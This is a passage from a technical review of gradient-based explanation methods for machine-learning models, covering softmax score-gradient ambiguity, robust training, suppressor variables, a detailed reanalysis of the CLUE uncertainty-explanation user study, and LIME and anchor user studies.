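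It is still unclear how much of this comes from the number of features alone. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a range of resolutions and found that adversarial examples were easier to make at higher resolutions. But they also found that real image classes were much more tightly clustered than most geometric explanations assume. The paper does not settle whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the design of neural networks.

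### Adding the same amount to every class score

Models A and B give different outputs for unrealistic inputs, so someone who could run them on made-up applicants would notice the difference. Classifiers also have an ambiguity that nobody could detect by testing inputs, even unrealistic ones.

A classifier usually computes a score fᵢ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

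pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Saliency maps often show the gradient of one class's score. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that adding the same function g(x) to every class's score doesn't change the softmax probabilities, because each exponential is multiplied by exp(g(x)), which cancels. But it adds ∇g to the gradient of each score. Since g can be any smooth function, the gradient of a class's score at a given input can take any value while the probabilities stay the same.

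The lender's logistic regression can be rewritten with two classes. The score for "repays" is 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1, and the score for "defaults" is 0. Now subtract 0.3 × income from both:

repays = −0.2 × income − 0.2 × debt − 1

defaults = −0.3 × income

Every applicant's probability of repayment is unchanged, but the slope of the "repays" score with respect to income has gone from 0.1 to −0.2, as if earning more made repayment less likely.

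The gradient of the log-probability doesn't have this problem:

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding ∇g to every score gradient adds it once in the first term and subtracts it once in the second, because the probabilities sum to 1, so it cancels out. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a large image network. After the network was altered in a way that didn't change its probabilities, heatmaps based on the scores highlighted the upper left corner of a photograph instead of the football in it, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

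This complicates the usual remedy for saturation, which is to explain the score instead of the probability. A safe version explains the difference between two class scores. This difference equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so g cancels. The difference also doesn't flatten out just because the softmax does. The single score in an ordinary logistic regression is already such a difference.

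If score gradients can be anything, it is unclear why those of real networks often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. They tested this on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, by training one network to improve this image model and another to worsen it. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy remained. The first network's gradients did well on this test, and the second's did worst.

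Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all four networks in the study to choose which pixels to replace in the inputs to a single ordinary network. Gradients from the network with the improved image model identified the ordinary network's irrelevant pixels better than that network's own gradients did. This result is hard to reconcile with reading a saliency map as an account of one particular model's reasoning. They advise practitioners to avoid score gradients where possible.

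### Robust training and readable gradients

The fourth network in that study, which also did well, was trained with a penalty on the size of its gradients. This is one way to make a network robust, meaning that small changes to its input have little effect on its output. The best-known way is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial examples that they generate using the network itself.

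In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with discovering that the gradients of robust image classifiers looked "significantly more human-aligned". An ordinary network's gradient tends to look like static, whereas a robust network's often shows the outline of the object. In the digit experiment by Bordt and colleagues, adversarial training raised the on-manifold fraction from 0.31 to 0.68.

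Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures of attributions, without telling them what the pictures were. The table shows how often participants preferred the picture with the larger on-manifold fraction.

| Question | Average on-manifold fractions | Times shown | Chose larger fraction | Chose smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which better highlights the object? (photographs) | 0.43 and 0.27 | 300 | 217 | 36 |
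| Which is more structured? (on-manifold and off-manifold parts, digits) | 1 and 0 | 600 | 580 | 0 |
| Which is more structured? (two attributions of one digit) | 0.38 and 0.32 | 600 | 315 | 143 |

The preference is strong and persists even when the fractions are close. But the study compared explanation methods and parts of attributions, not robust and ordinary networks, so it supports the claim about robust networks only indirectly. It also measured what looked structured to people, without testing whether they could predict what the model would do.

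Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust networks have readable gradients because they are robust mainly off the manifold. They prove that, for very small random noise, a model is insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies close to the manifold. They argue that robust training should produce this insensitivity. A penalty on the gradient shrinks slopes in every direction, but a network needs its on-manifold slopes to classify the data correctly and can lose its off-manifold slopes without classifying the data any worse. In the lender's example, the squared length of the gradient is 0.5 for model A and 13 for model B. Both fit the applicants equally well, so training with this penalty would produce model A.

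Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. As they increased the robustness penalty, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell steadily while sensitivity to on-manifold noise barely changed. With a still stronger penalty, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The gradients looked most like natural image structure at an intermediate setting, so more robustness doesn't always mean more readable gradients. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of why training has this effect.

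In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) partly explain this sparsity for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. Adversarial training usually lets an attacker change every pixel by up to a small amount ε. On a linear model, the worst such attack moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Training against it therefore works like a penalty on that sum, a type of penalty long known to push many values to or near zero. Lunk and colleagues proved that as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the solutions approach a best possible classifier that also keeps this sum and the network's complexity low. The proof covers a training objective that matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions.

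A sparse map is easier to look at, but its zeros are easy to misread. The sum of absolute slopes is 5 for model B and 1 for model A, so the penalty rules out B. The sum is also 1 for a model that uses only the income on the application form, so the penalty can't distinguish that model from A. A score of zero for payroll income would not mean that the lender ignores what people earn, because the model still uses the income on the form.

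A readable explanation can be untrustworthy for other reasons too. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) finds that adversarial training makes maps sparser and more stable under input noise, but can make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the model. They consider alignment with the data necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

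Whether the off-manifold part of a gradient needs to be removed depends on what the user wants to know. That part accurately describes the model, but it is useless to an applicant deciding whether to ask for a raise. An engineer checking how the model copes with corrupted or hostile inputs needs exactly that information. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) made the same split inside language models and found that much of the useful signal in a gradient-based readout came from the off-manifold part. Robust training avoids the choice by shrinking the off-manifold part. It also tends to produce smoother models, for which gradients can be informative, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* notes. But robust training changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of a model already in use.

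### Large weights on uninformative features

Linear weights can mislead even when every combination of features is realistic. Suppose one microphone picks up speech plus engine noise, and a second picks up only the noise:

x₁ = speech + noise

x₂ = noise

The best model of the speech is x₁ − x₂, with weights of 1 and −1. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of equations to show that reading weights as importance makes the two features look equally important. But the second microphone picks up no speech. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. It has no association with what the model predicts, but it lets the model cancel noise in another feature.

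Haufe and colleagues pointed this out in 2014, in a critique of how researchers interpret linear models. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes their alternative, which is to report each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of its weight. In the example, the output is the speech. Its covariance with x₁ is the variance of the speech, and its covariance with x₂ is zero if speech and noise are independent. The suppressor, x₂, then gets no importance, as a user interested in the data would want.

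A linear model trained to minimise squared error can give weight to a feature uncorrelated with the target, as it does with the suppressor in the microphone example. If speech and noise both have a variance of 1, the best model using x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding the uncorrelated x₂ brings it down to zero. Srinivas and colleagues overlook this case when they argue in passing that such a model must give zero weight to any feature uncorrelated with the target.

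*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example in which a disease marker has a different normal level in men and women. If the normal level is 10 for women and 14 for men, and the disease adds 3 for both, a good model subtracts 4 from the marker for men, so being male has a weight of −4. A doctor could take this to mean that the disease is rarer in men, even if it is equally common in both sexes. The weight correctly reflects that, if a man and a woman have the same marker level, the man is less likely to be ill. *cc-Shapley* (2026) identifies this as collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated when we fix something they both affect. Sex and disease are unrelated in the population, but among people with a marker level of about 13.5, the women are probably ill and the men are probably healthy.

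Users can still answer some questions correctly from the weights. An auditor can see that the model uses a patient's sex, and a technician can see that the model will no longer subtract the noise if the second microphone fails.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that explanations which give importance to suppressors can't answer causal questions about the world, and that following advice based on them may lead people to change things that have no effect on the real outcome. A quieter engine lowers both microphone readings by the same amount, so the model's estimate of the speech doesn't change, though the weight of −1 on the second microphone might suggest that it would rise.

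Developers looking for shortcuts face a similar difficulty. A shortcut is a feature that happens to go with the right answer in the training data, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that a watermark can also receive a high score because the model uses it to cancel unwanted variation, even if the watermark carries no information about the class. A model that relies on the watermark as a shortcut may fail when it disappears, while a model that only uses it to cancel variation doesn't necessarily get worse. Feature attributions alone can't distinguish the two, so a developer would have to check how the watermark relates to the classes in the data.

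## The study in which sensitivity did worse than random examples

Slopes can mispredict a model's output far from the input where they were calculated, and they can point toward inputs that never occur. These problems harm users only if they lead to wrong conclusions. The CLUE paper, which Antorán and colleagues presented in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, includes an experiment on whether they do. The researchers asked students to predict when a model would be uncertain. Students who saw examples made with gradients got fewer answers right than those who saw examples drawn at random.

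The paper is about explaining a model's uncertainty rather than its predictions. In one example, a doctor uses software to decide whether to give a patient a treatment. If the software's answer is very uncertain, the doctor shouldn't rely on it, but an explanation of the uncertainty could point the doctor to whatever is unusual about the patient.

### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary neural network has one set of weights. Many other sets would fit the training data about as well, but they may give different predictions for inputs unlike anything in that data. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over sets of weights. To make a prediction, researchers usually draw a sample of sets from the distribution, run the input through the network with each set, and average the results. Antorán and colleagues used 100 sets of weights for tabular data and 300 for images.

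The sample lets researchers split uncertainty into two kinds. Suppose a bank samples just two networks, and both give an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. This uncertainty is aleatoric, perhaps arising because the application form leaves out whatever decides the outcome, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. Now suppose the networks give a second applicant 99% and 1%. The average is still 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from the networks' disagreement, which data on more applicants of this sort would help resolve.

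Entropy can measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.693 for each applicant. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the two networks' separate entropies, which is 0.693 where they agree and 0.056 where they disagree. Subtracting this average from 0.693 gives the epistemic uncertainty, which is zero where they agree and 0.637 where they disagree.

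### Averaging the slopes of uncertainty

The only method Antorán and colleagues knew of for explaining such uncertainty came from Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*. It takes the slope of the uncertainty H with respect to a feature at each of N test inputs, drops the signs and averages:

Iᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ |∂H(xₙ)/∂xₙ,ᵢ|

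The result is one score per feature for the whole dataset, and practitioners can calculate it separately for the two kinds of uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues first tried the method on made-up data in which they knew where the uncertainty came from. They generated 500 points from the formula

y = 7 sin(x₁) + 3 |cos(x₂/2)| × ε

where ε is random noise. In this formula x₁ sets the shape of the curve and x₂ sets the amount of noise. As they had hoped, x₁ scored high for epistemic uncertainty and x₂ for aleatoric uncertainty.

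The method also gave a useful warning on real data from a ship's gas turbine. The temperature and pressure of the air entering the compressor were constant across all records. The network had learned no effect for either feature, so ordinary sensitivity analysis gave them low scores. But their epistemic scores were high, because the network's predictions would become very uncertain if either value changed. An engineer could take this as a reason to monitor the two readings.

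Depeweg and colleagues acknowledged that their method, like all sensitivity analysis, considers each variable in isolation. Antorán, in an MPhil thesis that also describes CLUE, adds that the scores can rank features wrongly for changes of realistic size. In a strongly non-linear model, shifting a low-scoring feature may change the uncertainty more than shifting a high-scoring one by the same amount.

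Uncertainty is especially hard to describe with slopes. Even in a logistic regression, the slope of the entropy is zero where the model is least certain. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, found that the squares of single features and the products of pairs of features dominate predictive uncertainty. A simple case shows where these terms come from. Suppose every sampled network is linear, with its own weights w₁, …, w_d. The variance of their outputs at an input x is

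Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ × Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where Cov is the covariance of two weights across the sample. Every term contains either the square of a feature or the product of two, although each network on its own is a straight-line model. With two features and independent weights of variance 1, the variance of the outputs is x₁² + x₂². At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, but moving either feature to 3 raises the variance to 9.

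### A single step along the gradient

Depeweg's scores describe a whole dataset, so Antorán and colleagues needed a version that would explain one input. They made one by taking a single step in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest:

x_c = x₀ − η∇H(x₀)

Here x₀ is the input the model is unsure about, η sets the length of the step, and x_c is an altered input that the model should be more certain about. The CLUE paper calls this method Local Sensitivity. Averaging the size of the changes over a test set gives Depeweg's scores multiplied by η.

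The CLUE team turned the slopes into altered inputs. Depeweg and colleagues had not proposed doing this, although José Miguel Hernández-Lobato was an author of both papers. A finding about these altered inputs therefore may not apply to Depeweg's scores or to a plain list of slopes.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Antorán and colleagues point out that too long a step can raise the uncertainty it is meant to lower. They conclude that the step size η has to be very small, which makes the method ineffective.

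Antorán also took a handwritten digit from MNIST with an aleatoric entropy of 0.856 and moved it one step along the gradient. The entropy fell to 0.125, but the result looked like the same digit covered in noise and was no clearer to a human reader. Antorán and colleagues describe such images as adversarial examples for uncertainty. When Antorán averaged the steps over the whole test set, the map of important pixels looked like white noise.

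### How CLUE searches for an example

CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model's output to change. CLUE looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model more certain.

To keep the change realistic, it uses a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an input. The decoder is trained on real data, so it turns most codes into inputs close to the data manifold. Antorán and colleagues used codes of 20 numbers for MNIST images, which have 784 pixels.

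CLUE searches for the code z that minimises

L(z) = H(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖₁, where x is the input decoded from z

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute changes to the features. A larger λ keeps the result closer to the original but reduces the uncertainty less. The search starts from the code of the original input. At each step, the program decodes the code, measures the model's uncertainty about the decoded input and that input's distance from the original, and adjusts the code to reduce the weighted sum of the two. It stops after at most 35 steps, and the last decoded input is the explanation, which the paper also calls a CLUE.

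CLUE also relies on gradients, but unlike Local Sensitivity, it recalculates the gradient after every step and moves through codes instead of raw features. The paper's main comparisons change both at once, so if Local Sensitivity does badly, the cause could be the straight-line approximation, the departure from realistic inputs, or both. A method that took many small steps through the raw features would help separate the two causes.

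The search can have several reasonable answers. One woman in the paper's criminal-justice data was over 45 and had one prior conviction. The model's prediction for her became certain if her charge was changed from a felony to a misdemeanour and her prior conviction was removed. It also became certain if she was changed to a man aged between 25 and 45. The search sometimes fails to lower the uncertainty much, though Antorán and colleagues say this is rare. It also needs a good autoencoder, because one that is too simple smooths away the unusual features that caused the uncertainty, and the explanation then contains changes unrelated to the model.

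### The comparison without people

Before involving people, Antorán and colleagues compared the methods by computer. They needed to know whether the altered input was really less ambiguous. Measuring only how far each method lowered the model's uncertainty wouldn't have shown this, because the noisy digit would have passed that test.

They therefore trained a separate generative model on each real dataset and generated artificial data from it, so that they could calculate how ambiguous any input was. They trained a Bayesian network on the artificial data, collected the inputs for which its predictions were uncertain, and used each method to alter them. They measured how much less ambiguous each input became according to the generative model, to assess aleatoric uncertainty, and how much the network's error fell, to assess epistemic uncertainty.

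A method that removes more uncertainty usually has to change the input more. Antorán and colleagues tried many settings for each method, such as different values of η, picked the one that best balanced removing uncertainty against changing the input, and scored it from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). They also included U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with expected values from a generative model. The table shows the score for epistemic uncertainty before the slash and the score for aleatoric uncertainty after it.

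| Dataset (features) | Local Sensitivity | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (4) | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.36 / 0.51 |
| COMPAS (7) | 0.71 / 0.13 | 0.71 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.31 |
| Wine (11) | 0.69 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.02 |
| Credit (23) | 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.29 | 0.45 / 0.63 |
| MNIST (784) | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.26 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.50 |

Local Sensitivity had the worst score in six of the ten comparisons, including both on MNIST. But it beat CLUE on aleatoric uncertainty for the wine data and for COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records that ProPublica compiled while investigating the COMPAS model. On COMPAS it had the best score of the three methods. Antorán and colleagues say this is because only two features, age and previous convictions, are needed to predict reoffending.

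The altered inputs scored well on COMPAS even though they didn't look like real people. Most of the features are categories, such as sex or race, and the network receives each one as a row of 0s with a single 1. A gradient step turns these into fractions or negative numbers that don't describe anybody.

### The user study

The user study tested forward simulation. In each question, participants saw two labelled examples, which the paper calls context points. The model was uncertain about one and certain about the other. Participants then had to say whether the model would be certain about a new case.

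In one question based on the COMPAS data, the uncertain context point was a white man under 25 who was charged with a misdemeanour, had reoffended before and had one prior conviction. The certain context point was a Black man, also under 25 and charged with a misdemeanour, who had not reoffended and had no prior convictions. The new case was a Hispanic man who matched the certain context point in everything but race.

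Only the certain context point differed between the four versions of the survey:

- **CLUE:** a CLUE search produced it from the uncertain context point.
- **Human-chosen:** another participant, who didn't take the main survey, picked a similar real case about which the model was certain.
- **Random example:** the researchers drew a certain case at random from the test set.
- **Local Sensitivity:** a gradient step from the uncertain context point produced it.

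Ten students took each version, and all had completed at least one machine learning course. Each student answered 18 questions, nine about COMPAS and nine about the LSAT data, which concerns the academic performance of law students. The survey included an extra question from each dataset to check that participants were paying attention, and the researchers discarded the results of one person who got both wrong.

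In a pilot, a participant chose the new cases from a mixed pool, without being told which ones the model was certain about. The participant matched each new case with a similar one about which the model was uncertain. This protected the study from the researchers' own biases, but it meant that every new case looked something like the uncertain context point beside it, even when the model was certain about the new case.

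These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Certain context point | Certain cases | Uncertain cases | LSAT | COMPAS | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 71.00 | 96.25 | 83.33 | 81.11 | 82.22 |
| Human-chosen | 38.00 | 92.50 | 61.11 | 63.33 | 62.22 |
| Random example | 31.00 | 100 | 62.22 | 61.11 | 61.67 |
| Local Sensitivity | 20.90 | 92.50 | 56.67 | 48.89 | 52.78 |

Antorán and colleagues concluded that linear explanations of a non-linear function "mislead practitioners and perform worse than random". By "random" they mean the random-example condition, in which students also had a real, correctly labelled case to learn from and got 61.67% of the answers right. The Local Sensitivity group scored slightly above the 50% expected from a coin flip.

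All four groups did well on cases where the model was uncertain and differed mainly on those where it was certain. The Local Sensitivity group recognised only about a fifth of the certain cases. Antorán and colleagues suggest that people hardly needed the certain context point to identify uncertain cases, because the pilot had already given them a relevant uncertain example for comparison.

They also say that Local Sensitivity did significantly worse on COMPAS than on LSAT, and they connect this with COMPAS having more features. Users gave 44 correct answers out of 90 on COMPAS and 51 out of 90 on LSAT. If we treat the answers as independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. The increase from four features to seven is also small compared with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the user study is weak evidence that gradient steps get less helpful as the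 number of features grows.

### How much the Local Sensitivity group could tell

The paper does not give the numbers of certain and uncertain cases, but we can work them out from the table. Each group gave 180 answers. All but one of the figures for certain cases are whole percentages, which fits 100 answers, and the figures for uncertain cases are all multiples of 1.25%, which fits 80. With ten people in each group, that makes ten certain cases and eight uncertain ones. The exception, 20.90%, is presumably a misprint for 21%, since 21 and 74 correct answers add up to the group's total of 95.

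A person who answered "certain" every time, without looking at the examples, would therefore have scored 55.6%, more than the Local Sensitivity group's 52.78%. The students in that group answered "uncertain" 153 times out of 180 (85%), although it was the right answer for only 44% of the questions. Someone who gave that answer equally often but at random would have scored about 46%, so scoring below 55.6% doesn't show that the group learned nothing.

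To measure how well a group could tell the two kinds of case apart, we can add its accuracy on certain cases to its accuracy on uncertain cases and subtract 1. The result is zero for anyone who ignores the case in front of them, whichever answer they favour, and 1 for someone who is always right. A negative result would mean that the examples had led people to the wrong answer more often than guessing would. These figures are also derived from the published table:

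| Certain context point | Correct answers out of 180 | "Uncertain" answers | Ability to tell cases apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 148 | 59% | 0.673 |
| Human-chosen | 112 | 76% | 0.305 |
| Random example | 111 | 83% | 0.310 |
| Local Sensitivity | 95 | 85% | 0.135 |

The Local Sensitivity group's discrimination was 0.135, less than half that of the random-example group but above zero. Someone who could only guess would have zero discrimination, as in the theorem about random guessing that some papers cite against feature attributions. If the answers are treated as independent, people who were only guessing would get a result at least as far from zero as 0.135 about 1% of the time.

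The students were also usually right when they answered "certain", which was rare. In the Local Sensitivity group, 21 of the 27 such answers were correct, compared with all 31 in the random-example group and 71 of 74 in the CLUE group. The six wrong "certain" answers in the Local Sensitivity group are the closest thing in the data to people being actively misled, and the group shown human-chosen examples also gave six.

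"Mislead" is therefore a strong word for this result. The study couldn't show that the gradient-made examples did harm, because it had no group that saw only the uncertain context point. The random examples, which Antorán and colleagues describe as a control for people who can solve the task without a relevant counterfactual, also carry information because each is a real case with a correct label. The gradient-made examples may just have been less informative.

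### Whether the gap could be chance

Antorán and colleagues found a clearly significant difference between CLUE and each of the other conditions. They did not report a test of Local Sensitivity against random examples, the comparison behind their claim.

Going by the paper's figures, one of its own tests, the Nemenyi test, would find no significant difference between random examples and Local Sensitivity. The test ranks the four conditions on each answer, with ties sharing a rank, and compares the average ranks. According to the paper, two averages must differ by at least 0.35 to be significantly different. Random examples averaged 2.56 and Local Sensitivity 2.73, a difference of only 0.17. CLUE averaged 2.15 and the closest other condition 2.55, a significant difference of 0.40.

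The paper also reports p-values from Wilcoxon tests, such as 0.000015 for CLUE against random examples. A version of the test that treats every answer as a separate observation gives almost the same values. This version gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between the Local Sensitivity group, with 95 correct answers, and the random-example group, with 111. That difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

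That calculation ignores that both groups faced the same mix of easy and hard questions. If we compare certain cases with certain cases and uncertain cases with uncertain cases, the p-value falls to about 0.02. But nobody had chosen this comparison in advance, and it is one of six possible pairs among the four conditions. Correcting for six comparisons raises the p-value to about 0.1.

Neither version accounts for the habits of individual students, some of whom probably favoured one answer throughout. A test on these answers also cannot account for the small number of questions. Everyone in a group took the same survey, so the result for certain cases depends on ten gradient-made examples and ten random ones. A different random draw might have given the control group better or worse examples. The gap may well be real, but this experiment is too small to establish it. The evidence for CLUE's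 lead over Local Sensitivity, 148 correct answers against 95, is much stronger.

### An example is not a list of slopes

The students in the Local Sensitivity group saw a person with altered features, presented as a case about which the model was certain, rather than a gradient. A linear sensitivity explanation in the usual form would have shown them how fast the uncertainty rises or falls with each feature. The study didn't test whether they would have made better use of that, for instance by noticing that prior convictions had a large slope, or been more confused.

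The length of the step, η, also matters. Readers of a list of slopes can decide how far to apply them, but the researchers had to choose η to produce an example. A smaller η would have made the examples look more like the uncertain context point, and a larger one would have made them less like real people. The students' accuracy therefore reflects both the gradient and the choice of η.

Unrealistic examples may partly explain the poor result, since a gradient step can turn a category such as sex or race into fractions. Human-chosen and random examples were all real cases, and both groups did better than the Local Sensitivity group on certain cases, with 38% and 31% correct against 21%. But the CLUE group got 71%, so realism alone can't explain most of CLUE's advantage.

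Similarity to the uncertain context point doesn't explain CLUE's advantage either. The human-chosen examples were similar by design, but the group shown them got only one more answer right than the group shown random examples. Antorán and colleagues conjecture that an autoencoder produces typical combinations of features, which are relevant to more new cases. Another possibility is that CLUE changes few features besides those that affect the model's uncertainty, so the contrast between the two context points shows people what to look for. A similar real person may also differ in ways that don't affect that uncertainty.

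### Smaller studies by the same team

The workshop version of the paper reports an earlier and harder user study. Antorán and colleagues showed people four to six labelled cases at once, with or without CLUEs for the uncertain ones, and asked 24 questions. Graduate students averaged 61% without CLUEs and 67% with them. People recruited online averaged 54% without and 59% with, and a group of online participants who all had degrees scored 63% with CLUEs. For epistemic uncertainty on LSAT, the students did worse with CLUEs (50%) than without them (65%).

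None of the groups in that study saw anything made with gradients, so it can't confirm the result for sensitivity, but it does show how much these scores depend on the design of the task. CLUEs improved the graduate students' score by six points, while in the later study the CLUE group scored 20 points higher than the next best group.

Antorán and colleagues also ran a small study with handwritten digits. They removed 520 sevens with a bar across the stem and 520 fours with a closed top from the training data, so that the model would be unsure about digits in these styles. Five graduate students who saw only labelled examples predicted the model's uncertainty correctly 67% of the time. Five others who also saw CLUEs reached 88%. This is encouraging for CLUE on images, but again no group saw examples made with gradient steps, which had looked like noise to the researchers.

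### Follow-ups

No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between gradient-made and random examples. Direct follow-ups have focused on improving CLUE. A CLUE is only one of many possible changes, so *δ-CLUE* (2021) produces a varied set of them within a fixed distance of the original input's code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a method that searches directly for varied explanations, and another that summarises them for practitioners who want to audit a model.

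Most research on explaining uncertainty has gone back to giving each feature a score, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). These newer methods are often more elaborate than a plain slope. Bley's, for example, calculates how the feature attributions of many networks vary together, which lets it score pairs of features. In the evaluations that *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* describes for such methods, researchers blur, reveal or reset the highest-scoring features and record how the model's uncertainty changes. These tests can show whether a feature matters to the model, but they involve no human participants, so they can't show whether the scores help anyone predict when the model will be unsure.

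Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) ran the closest later experiment with people, reported in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*. They recruited 180 people online and split them between two tasks, one about predicting incomes and one about employees leaving a company. Participants saw three cases and had to pick the one where a logistic regression's confidence would be highest. Some saw examples of changes that would raise or lower the confidence, some saw graphs of confidence against one feature, and some saw no explanation. Both kinds of explanation clearly improved people's scores on both tasks. No group saw gradients, so the study supports counterfactual explanations of confidence but doesn't show that they work better than gradients.

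Le and colleagues also asked participants to explain each answer, and these explanations showed that people often assume straight-line trends even without seeing a gradient. In the task about employees, some categories, such as job levels, appeared as numbers. Among participants who saw examples, the researchers classified 41 errors involving such features, and 39 came from assuming that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. Among those who saw graphs, the assumption was less common but still accounted for 21 of 27 errors. People who already think this way may readily apply a slope far beyond the range where it holds.

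Other participants made the opposite mistake and looked for the closest match instead of a trend. One saw an example in which the model was most confident that an employee with a daily rate of 400 would leave. The question offered rates of 200, 201 and 247. The participant chose 247 because it was nearest to 400, although the examples showed confidence rising as the rate fell.

If the students in the CLUE study reasoned by matching, that would explain much of the pattern in their answers. Every new case resembled the uncertain context point. A random person, or an unrealistic one made by a gradient step, would rarely look like a better match, so students in those groups would answer "uncertain" most of the time, as they did. A CLUE stays close to the uncertain context point but differs in the features that matter, so the new case has a chance of matching it better. Matching explains the results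 for human-chosen examples less well, since those were also similar to the context point but helped little. Asking the students for their reasons, as Le and colleagues did, would be a simple way to check.

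## What other user studies found

The CLUE study found that students did badly with examples made with gradients, but it couldn't establish why. People who have an explanation can still mispredict a model for three reasons: the explanation is wrong about the model, they apply a correct explanation to a case or a change it doesn't cover, or they ignore the explanation.

All three could happen to the loan applicant. Faulty software might report that extra debt raises the chance of repayment. Or the software might correctly report 5 points per thousand dollars, and the applicant might wrongly expect 50 points from paying off ten thousand. Or the applicant might ignore the numbers and go by what friends say about banks. The bank would need a more accurate method in the first case, a stated range over which the figure holds in the second, and a clearer presentation in the third. Researchers can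 tell these cases apart only if they know how accurate the explanation is and can see whether people relied on it.

User studies have mostly tested LIME, SHAP and similar methods, or the weights of linear models, rather than the gradients of neural networks. These studies still show how people handle an explanation that gives one number per feature.

### Whether people stretch linear weights too far

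Two years after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argued in *Anchors* (2018) that people would misapply it because of a problem they called "unclear coverage". A LIME explanation describes how a model behaves near one input, but readers can't tell which other inputs count as near. For example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in the review "This movie is not bad". That is right for this sentence, but a reader might then expect the model to treat "not" as praise in a review that says "not good".

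An alternative, called an anchor, is a rule such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model will predict a positive review". A program searches for rules that hold for at least 95% of random variations on the input. Readers know the rule doesn't apply if either word is missing.

To estimate the error from using LIME explanations beyond the cases they were made for, Ribeiro and colleagues wrote a program that used each explanation to predict the model's output for every case in a test set. The program was right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and the model. It did only slightly better on logistic regressions (77% to 81%), although their scores are exactly linear. So curvature can't be the only source of error. Another may be that LIME leaves out features with small weights.

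They then tested both kinds of explanation on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students predicted what a model would do in four tasks: estimating whether a person earns more than $50,000, estimating whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and answering questions about each of two pictures. They started without an explanation, then saw one, and in the first two tasks they then saw a second. They were to answer only if very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of questions that students answered, and the number after it is the percentage of those answers that were correct.

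| Explanations seen | Income | Rearrest | Picture 1 | Picture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6 / 54.8 | 63.5 / 83.1 | 39.8 / 61.5 | 30.8 / 68.4 |
| One from LIME | 89.2 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 98.1 | 71.5 / 57.5 | 54.2 / 76.3 |
| One anchor | 43.1 / 100 | 24.6 / 97.8 | 31.9 / 93.0 | 27.3 / 98.9 |
| Two from LIME | 78.5 / 89.9 | 63.1 / 72.9 | – | – |
| Two anchors | 62.3 / 87.4 | 45.4 / 95.8 | – | – |

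The first picture gives the best evidence that people applied the weights too broadly. Seeing a LIME explanation made students more confident, and they answered 72% of the questions instead of 40%, but a slightly smaller share of their answers was correct. In the other three tasks, though, one LIME explanation made students' answers more accurate.

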